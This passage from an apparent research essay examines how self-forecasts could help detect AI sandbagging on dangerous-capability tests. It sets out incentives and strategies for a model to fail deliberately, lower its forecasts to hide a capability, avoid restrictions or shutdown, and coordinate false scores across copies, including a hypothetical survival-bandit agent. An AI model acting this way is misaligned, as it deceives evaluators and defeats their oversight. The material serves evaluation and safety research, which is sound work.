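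Their main result is that proper scoring rules generally do not reward fixed points. For any strictly proper rule, they construct cases with exactly one honest forecast, but a different forecast scores higher. They also show that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the highest-scoring report is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty.

For example, suppose that a forecast of 80% would be exactly right, and that raising or lowering the forecast by one point moves the true probability by 0.2 points in the same direction. Under the Brier penalty, the best forecast to report is 90%, although the true probability is then only 82%. The exaggeration adds 0.0064 to the expected penalty, but it also makes the outcome more predictable, which lowers the penalty by 0.0124, so the total falls from 0.16 to 0.154. If the honest forecast were 20%, the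 best one to report would be 10%, so in both cases the forecaster exaggerates away from 50%.

Oesterheld and colleagues also give an upper limit on the error. For the Brier score with two outcomes, the error is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the example, the limit is 0.2 × 40, or 8 points, which equals the actual error. Weak influence therefore allows only small errors, which is another reason to run the test in a fresh conversation that doesn't contain the forecast.

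When there are two outcomes and a known limit on how much the forecast can influence them, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like, but accuracy then matters much more at some probabilities than at others. If each percentage point of change in the forecast changes the outcome's probability by half a point, keeping the error under about 0.7 points with their rule makes accuracy near 67% matter about 360 times as much as accuracy near 50%. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has some version of this problem. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A pass-or-fail forecast has two outcomes, but a forecast that gives a probability for every possible score on a 100-task test has 101. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) also finds that strictly proper rules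 fail to deter manipulation, and offers a simple class of rules that does deter it for yes-or-no questions.

In the extreme case, a model can hit any score up to its ability, though experiments would have to show whether real models can do this. Every forecast between zero and the model's ability is then a fixed point, because the model can make any of them come true. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that when a yes-or-no question has several self-fulfilling answers, the scoring rule favours either the highest or the lowest. On the 60% task, the highest is 0.6, with a penalty of 0.24, and the lowest is 0, with no penalty. So even a rule that guaranteed honest forecasts, as Oesterheld and colleagues define them, could reward deliberate failure.

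They also describe training methods that avoid the problem by improving the forecast while holding the outcome fixed. For self-forecasts, this would mean rewarding the model for accuracy in the forecasting conversation and only for solving tasks in the test conversation. Training would then never reward the model for failing a task to match its forecast. A model that understood this setup and cared about both rewards could still coordinate its forecasts with its test performance, but the training would not teach it to do so.

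The worry about sabotage is older than language models. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) note that if a company runs an internal betting market on whether a product release will succeed, an employee may profit from sabotaging the release. They identify the proper scoring rules that avoid such incentives and find that using those rules can require the company to overpay.

### Paying for ambitious forecasts

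Soviet managers both predicted and controlled their factories' output. A manager whose bonus depended on beating the plan had good reason to understate what the factory could produce. A reform introduced in 1971 let each enterprise choose its own target and made the bonus rise with both the target and output. In *The new Soviet incentive model*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1976) explained why this should encourage honesty.

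When applied to a test, the scheme gives a model β for each point it forecasts, adds α for each point it scores above the forecast, and deducts γ for each point below, where α < β < γ. The Soviet version started from a tentative target and bonus set by the planners, which changes the totals but not the incentives. In one example, α is 0.2, β is 0.4, γ is 0.6, and the model can score 60.

| Forecast | Score | Calculation | Payment |
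|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0.4 × 60 | 24 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.4 × 40 + 0.2 × 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.4 × 40 | 16 |
| 80 | 60 | 0.4 × 80 − 0.6 × 20 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model gets the largest reward by forecasting 60 and scoring 60. If α were larger than β, it would get a larger reward by forecasting low and then beating the forecast. If γ were smaller than β, it would get a larger reward by forecasting a higher score than it can reach. The Soviet rules set α at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above it.

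With these numbers, the reward equals 0.4 for each point scored minus 0.2 for each point of error in either direction. A model that gives up a point to make a low forecast come true gains 0.2 from the smaller error but loses 0.4 from the lower score. Under the Brier penalty, a model lost nothing by scoring lower, which is why deliberate failure was the best strategy there.

Most models do not know exactly what they will score. Let P be the probability that the model scores at least its forecast, and consider raising the forecast by one point. If the score turns out high enough, the model receives β for that point instead of α and gains β − α. If not, it receives β but pays γ, and loses γ − β. The best forecast is where the expected gain and loss are equal:

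P(β − α) = (1 − P)(γ − β), which gives P = (γ − β)/(γ − α).

With coefficients of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, P is one half, so the model does best to forecast its median score. Raising γ to 1.0 makes P = 0.75, and the model should then forecast a score it has a 75% chance of reaching. If it expects to score around 60 with a standard deviation of 10, it should forecast about 53. An evaluator who knows the coefficients can correct for this caution, which would otherwise look like underconfidence.

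Weitzman adds that a risk-averse forecaster will make an even lower forecast. An enterprise about to miss its target may also work harder to reach it. Snowberger's *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1977) extended the analysis of both risk aversion and effort. In an AI test, fixed limits on time and attempts would restrict the extra effort. Cheating is the larger concern, because an extra point is worth 0.6 when a model is below its forecast but only 0.2 when it is above.

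Weitzman called the scheme a clever innovation but wanted to see how it worked in practice. In *Lecture I*, a set of university slides, Grigoriadis concludes that letting enterprises volunteer higher targets did not work. This is weak evidence, and Soviet factories had many other problems.

### When looking weak is worth more than the reward

The scheme assumes that the model wants only the payment. Suppose developers will release the model without restrictions if it scores below 50, and the model values this. The model that can score 60 collects 19.6 instead of 24 if it forecasts and scores 49. It will sandbag if unrestricted release is worth more to it than the 4.4 it gives up.

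The scheme also makes this sandbagging harder to detect. A model that forecast 60 and then scored 49 would receive a reward of only 17.4, so a sandbagging model has an incentive to lower its forecast to match its score, which removes the gap between the two. Without a reward for accuracy, it would have less incentive to do this. It seems better to use such rewards when training models to forecast on ordinary tasks, and to offer none in the evaluation itself.

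Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, illustrate how much a model could have at stake outside the test. Their imaginary agent wants to do harmful things and values each point it scores on tests of dangerous capability. If its running total reaches a limit, the evaluators shut it down. If the total stays below the limit, the agent may act freely for a further period. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, a larger reward from that later period makes the agent more willing to hold back during the test.

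One simulation has 50 tasks and a limit of 1,000 points, and the agent's most dangerous action earns 78.4 points on average. The agent's best strategy is to take that action for roughly the first 5 to 10 tasks and then mix in weaker ones. It can collect fewer than 1,000 points during the test but 78,400 in a free period of 1,000 steps, so a bonus for accurate forecasting would have to be very large to matter. These numbers are assumptions about a hypothetical agent, not measurements of a real model.

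A larger bonus might not help, because a model whose goals were fixed in earlier training might not care about the reward at all. The bonus could perhaps be enormous, since a reward in training is just a number. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats rewards for AI agents as free and unlimited. It shows that when several agents have different enough beliefs about one another, a designer can in theory bring about any outcome by scoring each agent's reports about the others and adjusting that agent's reward. But the paper assumes that the agents care about whatever reward the designer sets.

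The alternative is to change the consequences of a low score. Bergemann and colleagues note that a model can hide a capability but can't fake one it lacks. In their example, the designer tests an AI and then caps the actions it may take. The AI reports its ability truthfully if a higher score never leads to a tighter cap. If more capable models are also better aligned, the designer can meet this condition and do as well as if they knew everything about the model. If more capable models are worse aligned, the ideal cap would tighten as capability rises, so strong models would imitate weak ones. The designer then can't do better than setting the same cap for every model, which they could do without the test.

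Dangerous-capability tests exist mainly because of the pessimistic case. Bergemann and colleagues quote safety policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that require more safeguards as capability rises. Such policies give a model that dislikes restrictions a reason to look weak. The paper's theoretical model is highly simplified, but this conflict does not depend on its details. Developers could reduce the incentive by requiring a serious attempt to elicit the model's full ability, as well as a low score, before relaxing safeguards.

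### Later targets

Even a model with no stake in the current decision might hold back if a good result makes future tests harder. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* describes how a Soviet factory that met its target received a higher one in later years, which gave its manager less reason to work hard. Weitzman acknowledged in 1976 that a new Soviet bonus scheme did not remove this problem, but he thought it helped by fixing the coefficients for five years, which delayed the consequences. His *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1979) modelled the trade-off between higher rewards now and more demanding targets later.

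The ratchet can defeat the payment scheme. Suppose each extra point today makes the next five tests harder, which lowers the model's payoff by 0.1 on each. The model gains 0.4 from the point now and loses 0.5 later, so it does best to lower both its forecast and its score. If only the next three tests were harder, the later loss would be 0.3 and the model would do best to make a full effort.

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, also observed substantial ratchet effects in laboratory experiments where firms could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. Competition in the labour market nearly eliminated these effects, but an AI model cannot take its skills to another developer, so that remedy is not available. However, Bain, Miller and colleagues, in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, question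 the conventional view that managers facing a ratchet will produce below their potential.

The ratchet incentive applies to an AI model only if later tests, perhaps including tests of its successors, matter to its goals. Evaluators can weaken the incentive by fixing the thresholds for a series of tests in advance, so that one good result doesn't raise the next requirement.

### People who understate what they can do

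People sometimes deliberately make inaccurate forecasts even when no bonus is at stake. Gibson and Sachau (2000) ran three studies of this behavior in *Sandbagging as a Self-Presentational Strategy*. They use "sandbagging" to mean either falsely predicting inability or feigning a poor performance, so the term includes people who forecast a low score and then make a real effort.

The first study produced a questionnaire that measures how inclined a person is to sandbag, and tested its reliability and validity. The second varied the pressure on participants to perform. Greater pressure led people with higher questionnaire scores to predict worse results on an upcoming task. In the third, participants gave their predictions to someone who was supposedly evaluating them. Those with higher questionnaire scores again predicted worse results, but only when the evaluator had no information about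 their past performance.

*Sandbagging in Competition* (Gibson, Sachau and colleagues, 2002) reported three further experiments. People thought the favourite was under more pressure, and habitual sandbaggers were more likely to sandbag when they were the favourite.

Human sandbaggers in these studies wanted to reduce the pressure on themselves and set a low baseline that they could then beat. A model doing the same would produce a negative forecast gap, because its score would exceed its forecast. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities worry more about a low forecast followed by an equally low score. It is also unclear whether anything like performance pressure affects language models. Still, the third study suggests an easy experiment in which evaluators tell the model in half of the forecasting conversations that they already have its results on similar tests, then check whether its forecasts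 are higher in those conversations.

### Gaming a self-forecast, and the replies

If a model lowers its forecast to match a deliberately low score, comparing the two won't reveal the sandbagging, so the evaluator needs an estimate that the model didn't tailor to the test. The evaluator could predict the score from other benchmarks, or have a user ask the model in a separate conversation whether it could handle a certain kind of job. A model that lowers its forecasts only in evaluations would give a higher estimate there, as long as it believed the conversation was ordinary use.

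A model can also be vague. It might answer that it will score "somewhere between 20% and 80%", or give every task a 50% chance. Such forecasts are hard to prove wrong, and an honest model may have good reason to give them. The evaluator can ask for a median and for the 25th and 75th percentiles, a range that should contain the score half of the time. Weitzman's formula can be used to train the model to report this range honestly. Coefficients of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 give the highest expected reward for reporting the true 25th percentile, and coefficients of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 do the same for the 75th. A model that gave a range much wider than its real uncertainty would lower its expected reward on both. In the evaluation itself, the evaluator should compare the ranges across subjects. If the model gives narrow ranges for programming, history and law but a very wide one for hacking, the evaluator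 should find out why.

A model that guesses why it is being asked for a forecast might lower the forecast to hide an ability, or raise it to seem helpful. Evaluators cannot rely on keeping the purpose secret, because models learn from public text, which will include descriptions of this check. Evaluators could instead ask for a forecast before every test, including the hundreds unrelated to safety, so that the model could not infer from the request which tests matter.

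The best time to ask a model for a forecast is before it has anything to gain from the answer. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and can record forecasts and scores from each copy, long before anyone decides about release. If a copy saved two months earlier forecast 60% and scored 58%, while the finished model forecasts 45% and scores 45%, the evaluator has reason to investigate the drop. The cause may be innocent, such as new refusals or deliberately removed knowledge. Early forecasts cannot catch a model that has understated its ability from the beginning. But a developer with a record of past performance is harder to mislead, like the human evaluators in Gibson and Sachau's third study.

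### Whether separate copies would stay consistent

Several of these replies assume that a dishonest model will contradict itself when asked about the same ability in different conversations. An honest model's answers agree because they reflect its actual ability, but a dishonest model has to choose the same false number in each conversation without knowing what it said in the others. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that a model should find it difficult to sandbag by the same amount in different contexts, so a sudden improvement in one context would be strong evidence of sandbagging.

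The opposing argument is that copies of a model have the same weights and tend to reason alike, so they do not need to communicate if each would independently choose the same number. Game theorists call an option that stands out to everyone a focal point. For example, people who must pick the same number between 1 and 100 without talking often choose 1, 50 or 100. A published safety threshold could also be a focal point, so scores and forecasts that cluster just below it deserve a closer look.

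Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on games of this kind. They asked the models 28 questions that psychologists and economists had given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, repeating each question 90 times, and measured how often two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. The models often matched or beat the human players, although people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. Groups of models from one family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups, which supports the worry about copies.

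Other results from the same experiments suggest that models may struggle to agree on a false score, which is a numerical task. The models consistently failed on tasks that needed numerical common sense, and more reasoning did not help. One model often wrote long justifications and then chose arbitrarily, for example by taking the first option in a shuffled list. However, the models were playing openly cooperative games, and none was trying to hide an ability.

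Ordinary answers are fairly stable from one conversation to the next. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) compares five models' answers to 270 questions, with each model answering each question ten times. Depending on the model, the answers were consistent on between 89.6% and 97.4% of the questions. The standard was lenient, because the ten answers only had to be more likely to support than contradict one another. A model could consistently describe itself as "moderately capable" while forecasting a score of 45% in one conversation and 65% in another.

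Honest agents can also behave differently when they repeat a task. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analyses 8,000 runs and counts how many different sequences of actions an agent used on each task. Accuracy was 82–87% on tasks where the agent used at most two sequences and 41–65% where it used four or more. Disagreement between copies may therefore mean only that the task is hard. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because agents that behaved consistently on the hardest questions were usually marked incorrect, though the marking was wrong in about 30% of those cases.

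Whether copies of a sandbagging model give similar forecasts probably depends on how the sandbagging arises. If training has given the model a fixed habit of understating its ability in one subject, every copy will share it, and their forecasts may agree closely. If each copy works out from its own conversation that it should look weak, small differences in wording could lead to different forecasts. Agreement between low forecasts is therefore poor evidence of honesty.

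Disagreement between forecasts can be more informative, but only when compared with a baseline from harmless tests. Suppose a model's forecasts on those tests vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 5 points. Two forecasts would then differ by 20 points or more only about once in 200 pairs. Now suppose the same model forecasts 65% on a hacking test in casual conversations and 45% in formal ones. The evaluator should repeat both versions several times, then check whether the change in wording produces the same difference on a harmless test.

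## Experiments in which models predict their success before trying

The worked example of a suspicious gap used invented numbers. It assumed that honest models forecast 20 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Several research groups have measured real gaps on tests where the models had no obvious reason to hold back, and nearly all of the models overestimated how well they would do. A self-forecast could still serve as a baseline if the error were always the same size, because an evaluator could subtract it. The size of the error therefore matters less than whether it is consistent across tests, and whether the forecast contains information the evaluator couldn't get elsewhere.

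### Single programming tasks

The most direct measurement is the first of three experiments in the December 2025 paper by Barkan and colleagues. It used 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark that checks each function the model writes against test cases. The researchers showed a model each problem, told it not to solve the problem, and asked how likely it was to get it right in one attempt. The model had to reply with only a percentage. The prompt also warned that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake.

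Despite the warning, every model tested from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose. The other two families showed no trend, so an evaluator could not have used earlier GPT models to work out how much to correct a new one's prediction.

Most models ranked the tasks better than chance, with an AUROC above 0.5. Only the Claude models improved at this as they became more capable, and most of them still ranked the tasks less accurately than several Llama and GPT models did.

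The July 2025 post by Barkan and colleagues shows how weak that ranking can be. It treats each task as a bet that wins 1 if the model solves it and loses 1 if the model fails, with the tasks weighted so that the model can solve half of them. GPT-4.1's forecasts were so high that a model acting on them would accept every bet and make no profit on average. Accepting only tasks with forecasts above a threshold, chosen with hindsight to maximize profit, raised GPT-4.1's profit to about 0.1 per task, compared with 0.5 for a model with perfect foresight. The profit is half the difference between the share of solvable tasks the model accepts and the share of unsolvable ones, so GPT-4.1 accepted solvable tasks at a rate only about 20 percentage points higher than unsolvable ones.

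This makes the average forecast more useful than individual forecasts for checking sandbagging, because subtracting a model's usual overestimate corrects the average but not a poor ranking of tasks by difficulty. The post acknowledges that easy and hard tasks in BigCodeBench may be difficult for anyone to tell apart, and there are no human forecasts for comparison.

The newest models in the paper, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 and have since been superseded. They also made their predictions and attempted the tasks with reasoning turned off, so the size of their errors isn't a reliable guide to the size of current models' errors.

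### Learning from failure

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether showing a model some of its own failures would correct its overconfidence. They offered the model nine programming tasks in a row as paid contracts. If it accepted one, it earned a dollar for a correct solution and lost a dollar for a wrong one, and it learned the outcome before the next offer.

The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that none had solved. Nine contracts, each with a solvable or unsolvable task, can form 512 sequences, and the experiment used each sequence once, so a model that accepted every contract would break even overall. In the prompt, the researchers told the model to treat its earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence.

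After eight contracts, every model still forecast a success rate above 50%. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only somewhat but became much choosier, and by the fifth contract it accepted about half of the offers, the ideal rate. Its profit rose, as did the profits of the other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. More capable models tended to learn more, although Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets. Most models became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, and several smaller models became worse.

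Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study that followed successive versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Sonnet and Haiku for two years. After doing badly on a task, the chatbots tended, if anything, to become more overconfident. Evidently only some models adjust to failure, so an evaluator who shows a model its past results before the dangerous test should also show them before the harmless one. Otherwise, the feedback could explain why the gap between predicted and actual scores differs between the two tests.

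Another model may make better use of a model's past results than the model itself does. Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their own measured behaviour on other parts of an evaluation and asked them to predict the rest. Across eight evaluations, the average correlation between prediction and result was 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28. An evaluator who has a model's past scores can therefore give them to a different model, which has less incentive to give a false prediction.

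The contracts also provide a second measure of confidence, namely which offers the model accepted. A model that forecasts a 75% chance of success and then declines an even bet either dislikes risk or doesn't act on its forecast. Barkan and colleagues found that each model kept fairly closely to a cut-off, accepting contracts with forecasts above it and declining those below. They used the cut-offs to calculate how much each model valued gains and losses. At a cut-off of p, the two sides of the bet balance:

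p × (value of a dollar won) = (1 − p) × (value of a dollar lost).

A cut-off of 80% therefore implies that losing a dollar counts four times as much as winning one. The researchers concluded that the models were risk-averse but roughly rational, and that they made poor decisions because they overestimated their chances of success.

The same decisions could also occur if models consistently discount their own forecasts. A model that states 80% but acts as though its chance were 50% would also show a steady cut-off. The calculated values can't distinguish between the two explanations, because under the formula more money is better than less for any cut-off between 0% and 100%. If models do discount their forecasts, an evaluator could get a better baseline by asking the model which of several hypothetical bets on its score it would accept. This is worth trying because the Sonnet models' decisions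 improved much more than their stated percentages.

### Agents on long tasks

Tests of dangerous capabilities often involve many steps, such as exploring a computer system and trying one approach after another. For their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs a fault in a software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models, including some with reasoning switched on.

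The instructions told the agents to try their best, but also said that the experiment was judging their estimates and not their success. If only accuracy matters, a model does best by failing on purpose and forecasting the failure, as the scoring rules in the previous section showed. The agents did not obviously do this, since all ten forecast more success than they had.

The researchers expected the forecasts to improve as the agents became familiar with a task, but most did not. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' ability to tell successes from failures rose early in the task and then fell below its starting level. They quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, and more slowly became as confident on tasks they went on to fail. Only four of the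 ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after submitting their work than after their first tool call. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

For the sandbagging check, the evaluator wants a forecast from before the attempt. Asking this early loses little, because for most of these models a later forecast would have been no more informative.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) came closer to the design of the check by having a separate agent, built on the same model, make the forecast. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines across four files. The agent that forecast beforehand could read the project's files and history but couldn't run or change any code. Other agents judged the work when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, and another reviewed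 the finished solution. The table shows average forecasts and success rates in percent.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35 | 22 | 27 |
| Forecast at 25% of the work | 67 | 87 | 58 |
| Forecast at 50% | 63 | 80 | 37 |
| Forecast at 75% | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| Forecast after the work | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

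The models that reviewed finished work gave estimates that were too high by 38, 55 and 34 points. Errors of about 40 points were therefore ordinary for these models, and in the earlier worked example, a gap of that size raised the chance of sandbagging from 5% to 28%.

Before the work began, Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts averaged 99%. A forecast that is always 99% is useless for detecting sandbagging, however the evaluator corrects it. Suppose the model scores 60% on a harmless test and 40% on a hacking test. The gaps between forecast and score are 39 and 59 points, and their difference is 20 points, the same as the difference between the two scores.

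For all three models, the forecasts made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than the reviews did. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of the forecasts made beforehand runs from 0.50 to 0.75. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution may make a reviewer overconfident. On a task about a web browser's dark mode, the agent that forecast beforehand gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk as getting one technical setting wrong for lack of documentation. The reviewer gave the finished solution, which looked sensible but was wrong, an 82% chance of being correct.

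The agents' confidence fell as they worked, and Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate ended up below its true success rate. But confidence fell by about the same amount on successful and failed attempts, so the drop was little help in predicting which attempts would fail. Opus 4.5 was overconfident by 31 points a quarter of the way through and underconfident by 10 points three-quarters of the way through. A correction based on harmless tests is therefore valid only for forecasts made at the same stage.

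Telling a reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by 11 points on successful solutions and 12 on failed ones, so the evaluator could have got the same improvement by subtracting a constant. For the other two models, the estimates fell more on failed solutions than on successful ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment used this instruction only for reviews of finished work. An evaluator could also ask a model for the most likely causes of failure before it forecasts its success, and measure whether that helps.

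The three models also made similar mistakes. On 87% of the tasks, the forecasts they made beforehand all fell on the same side of 50%, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Asking a second model to predict the first one's success may therefore only repeat the first model's optimism, a problem that other models' actual scores don't have.

None of these experiments measures how much one model's gap varies across many tests. They mostly report one average error for each model on each benchmark, but the worked example also needed a standard deviation. Estimating it would require running the same model on a dozen or more harmless tests, with the same forecasting prompt, and recording the gap on each. Without the standard deviation, an evaluator can't tell whether a gap 20 points above a model's usual one is rare.

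### Newer models

All the models in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment have successors, which may not make the same errors. As the *AgentTime* results showed, at least one later model rates its finished work too low. Blandfort and Pawar provide the best evidence on whether newer models predict their own success more accurately. They tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are no longer the strongest models available, alongside six smaller models.

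On four evaluations without long tasks, including the capability test, the correlation between models' predictions from a description and their results was only 0.02 higher for the larger models than for the smaller ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. When the models could see the exact questions, the correlations were 0.36 for the larger models and 0.32 for the smaller ones. Brief reasoning helped two of the three larger models predict their results from the questions. It helped just as much when they predicted how AI agents in general would do, which suggests that reasoning improved their judgment of the questions rather than their knowledge of their own abilities.

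On the capability test, mostly the same subjects are hard for every model. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation across subjects was specific to the model. This estimate doesn't cover overall scores, which can differ greatly between models that have the same strong and weak subjects.

Newer models can also misjudge how a change in the prompt will affect them. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* gives an example in which GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 623. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. In a separate conversation, both models saw the added statement and predicted that it would not change their answer. One example doesn't show how common such mistakes are, but it is a reason to show the model the exact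 wording and format of the test before it forecasts, since the forecast may not apply if the prompt later changes.

### Training models to forecast

If models forecast badly by default, developers could train them to do it better. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. The models did this well on the kinds of question they had trained on. The skill partly carried over to other kinds, but the probabilities were less well calibrated there.

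Since then, the predictions people want from models have become harder. An agent's success depends on a long series of actions, so an agent that knows everything it needs can still fail because it misreads an error message halfway through. Kaddour and colleagues therefore replaced P(IK) with P(IS), the probability that "I succeed".

The other early study, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a model knows something about itself that an outsider could not learn. The researchers trained models to predict features of their own answers to short prompts. They also trained a second model on the first model's answers and asked it to make the same predictions. The first model predicted itself better, which the researchers took as evidence that it had such knowledge, or "privileged access". The method worked on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

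Later work by Blandfort and Pawar gives reasons to doubt that this would help with a test score. They consider other models' measured behaviour a stronger comparison than a second model trained on a limited number of examples. They also distinguish a single answer from a success rate. The causes of a particular answer are present in the computation that produces it, so training could plausibly teach the model to report them. No single computation contains the success rate across 200 tasks, so the model would have to learn that rate as a separate fact.

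In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) looked more closely at what such training teaches. They tested ten small models with public weights on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without written reasoning, so the researchers could read off the exact probability each model gave to each option. They treated the probability of the correct option as the model's accuracy on that question. They then trained each model, with a small added component that outputs one number, to predict this accuracy before answering.

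Before training, the models' stated confidence in words had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics excluded from the training. Part of that improvement may come from reading the forecast from the added component instead of the model's words, but training clearly made a large difference.

On questions unlike the training data, however, the trained forecasts tracked the model's consistency more closely than its accuracy. Consistency is how strongly the model favours one answer over the others. Yax and colleagues define it as 1 minus the ratio of the entropy of the model's answer probabilities to the highest possible entropy, so it is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one.

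Consistency and accuracy usually go together, because a model that can answer a question correctly will tend to give the same answer each time. They diverge when the model puts high probability on a wrong answer. Suppose a question has four options, and the model gives 97% probability to one wrong option and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy on the question is 1%, but its consistency is 0.88, so a forecast based on consistency would wrongly predict success.

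On medical questions, the trained forecasts of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The model forecast high scores on many questions that it reliably got wrong, and never forecast less than 25%, the score from guessing. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When models trained on arithmetic made forecasts on science or medicine, their forecasts followed consistency instead.

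Yax and colleagues think a model may be unable to tell which of its beliefs are false, because it learned the true and false ones from the same kind of text and can assign both the same confidence. To learn that it is usually wrong about a topic, the model needs information about its own results on that topic or a similar one.

A developer can gain only so much by training a model's forecasts on harmless questions and then using them on dangerous ones. Suppose that training makes the model's average forecast match its score in ordinary subjects, and the evaluator then gives it a test about pathogens. The model has firm but false beliefs about 15% of the questions, forecasts a 90% chance of success on them, and gets nearly all of them wrong. Those questions alone add about 13 points to the gap between its forecast and its score, and a task-by-task analysis would also flag them as confident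 failures.

Elicitation should help distinguish such mistakes from sandbagging. A single correct demonstration was enough to raise the scores of Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models, but it would not correct a model's false beliefs about unrelated questions, so an honest but mistaken model's score should rise much less.

The results come from small models answering without reasoning, and a larger model that can work through a question may notice some of its own errors. Because the training teaches a model to predict its measured accuracy, a model that deliberately fails during measurement will learn to predict the lowered score. Developers should therefore collect the training data on tasks where they have good reason to believe the model is trying.

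Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own results and then measured them again. The models predicted the recorded behaviour better than before, but their behaviour had changed, so their predictions partly described how they behaved before training. The improvement was also mostly limited to the kind of prediction they had practised. Training on overall rates improved predictions of rates from a description, but not predictions made after reading the exact questions.

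A developer can keep forecast training from affecting the test score by using two copies of the model, training one to forecast and testing the original. Yax and colleagues effectively did this, because their trained models could no longer answer questions and predicted the accuracy of the untrained originals. However, the developer must train a new forecaster whenever the model changes.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* reports more success with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct predictions instead of giving it records to imitate. The researchers built training questions from roughly 100 public datasets and trained models from three open families. On average, the models improved at several kinds of question about their own behaviour, including some not used in training. The gains did not consistently depend on privileged access to the model's workings,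 so an outside model might have learned to make many of the same predictions.

The scoring method in that work, which compares each model with a simple rule based only on the model's average behaviour, is also useful for the sandbagging check. If a change in the prompt alters a model's answer 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time and requires no self-knowledge. Forecasts of success need the same comparison, because a model that solves 90% of its tasks can get a Brier score of 0.09, which looks excellent, by forecasting 90% for every task.

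Training improves a model's self-forecasts, mostly on material similar to its training data. The amount of transfer varied across these experiments, perhaps because of the range of the training data or the method, but the tasks differ too much to tell. None of the three 2026 projects trained models to forecast their success on long technical tasks such as finding security flaws, where evaluators would most want to use self-forecasts.

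### Predicting the overall score from outside

The check mainly needs a model to forecast its overall score. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* measured how well a model can predict such scores for other systems, which gives a baseline that a self-forecast ought to beat. The researchers collected 2,290 results from published papers and described each test and how it was run, leaving out dataset names and scores. The forecasting model then predicted each result on a scale from 0 to 100.

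GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 14.6 points on the 1,523 results from 2025. Predicting the overall average every time would have given an error of 23.0. GPT-5 did slightly worse with minimal reasoning, at 15.5, and the smaller open models did little better than always predicting the average, or did worse. GPT-5's error was 15.1 points on coding tests and 15.8 on safety tests.

GPT-5 also gave a confidence rating with each prediction, and its more confident predictions were more accurate. When the researchers kept only predictions above a high confidence threshold, the average error fell to as little as 9.9 points. In a further trial, GPT-5 could search the web while predicting 79 results from newly published papers. Its average error was 14.0 points overall and 9.3 points on the 23 predictions with confidence above 50%.

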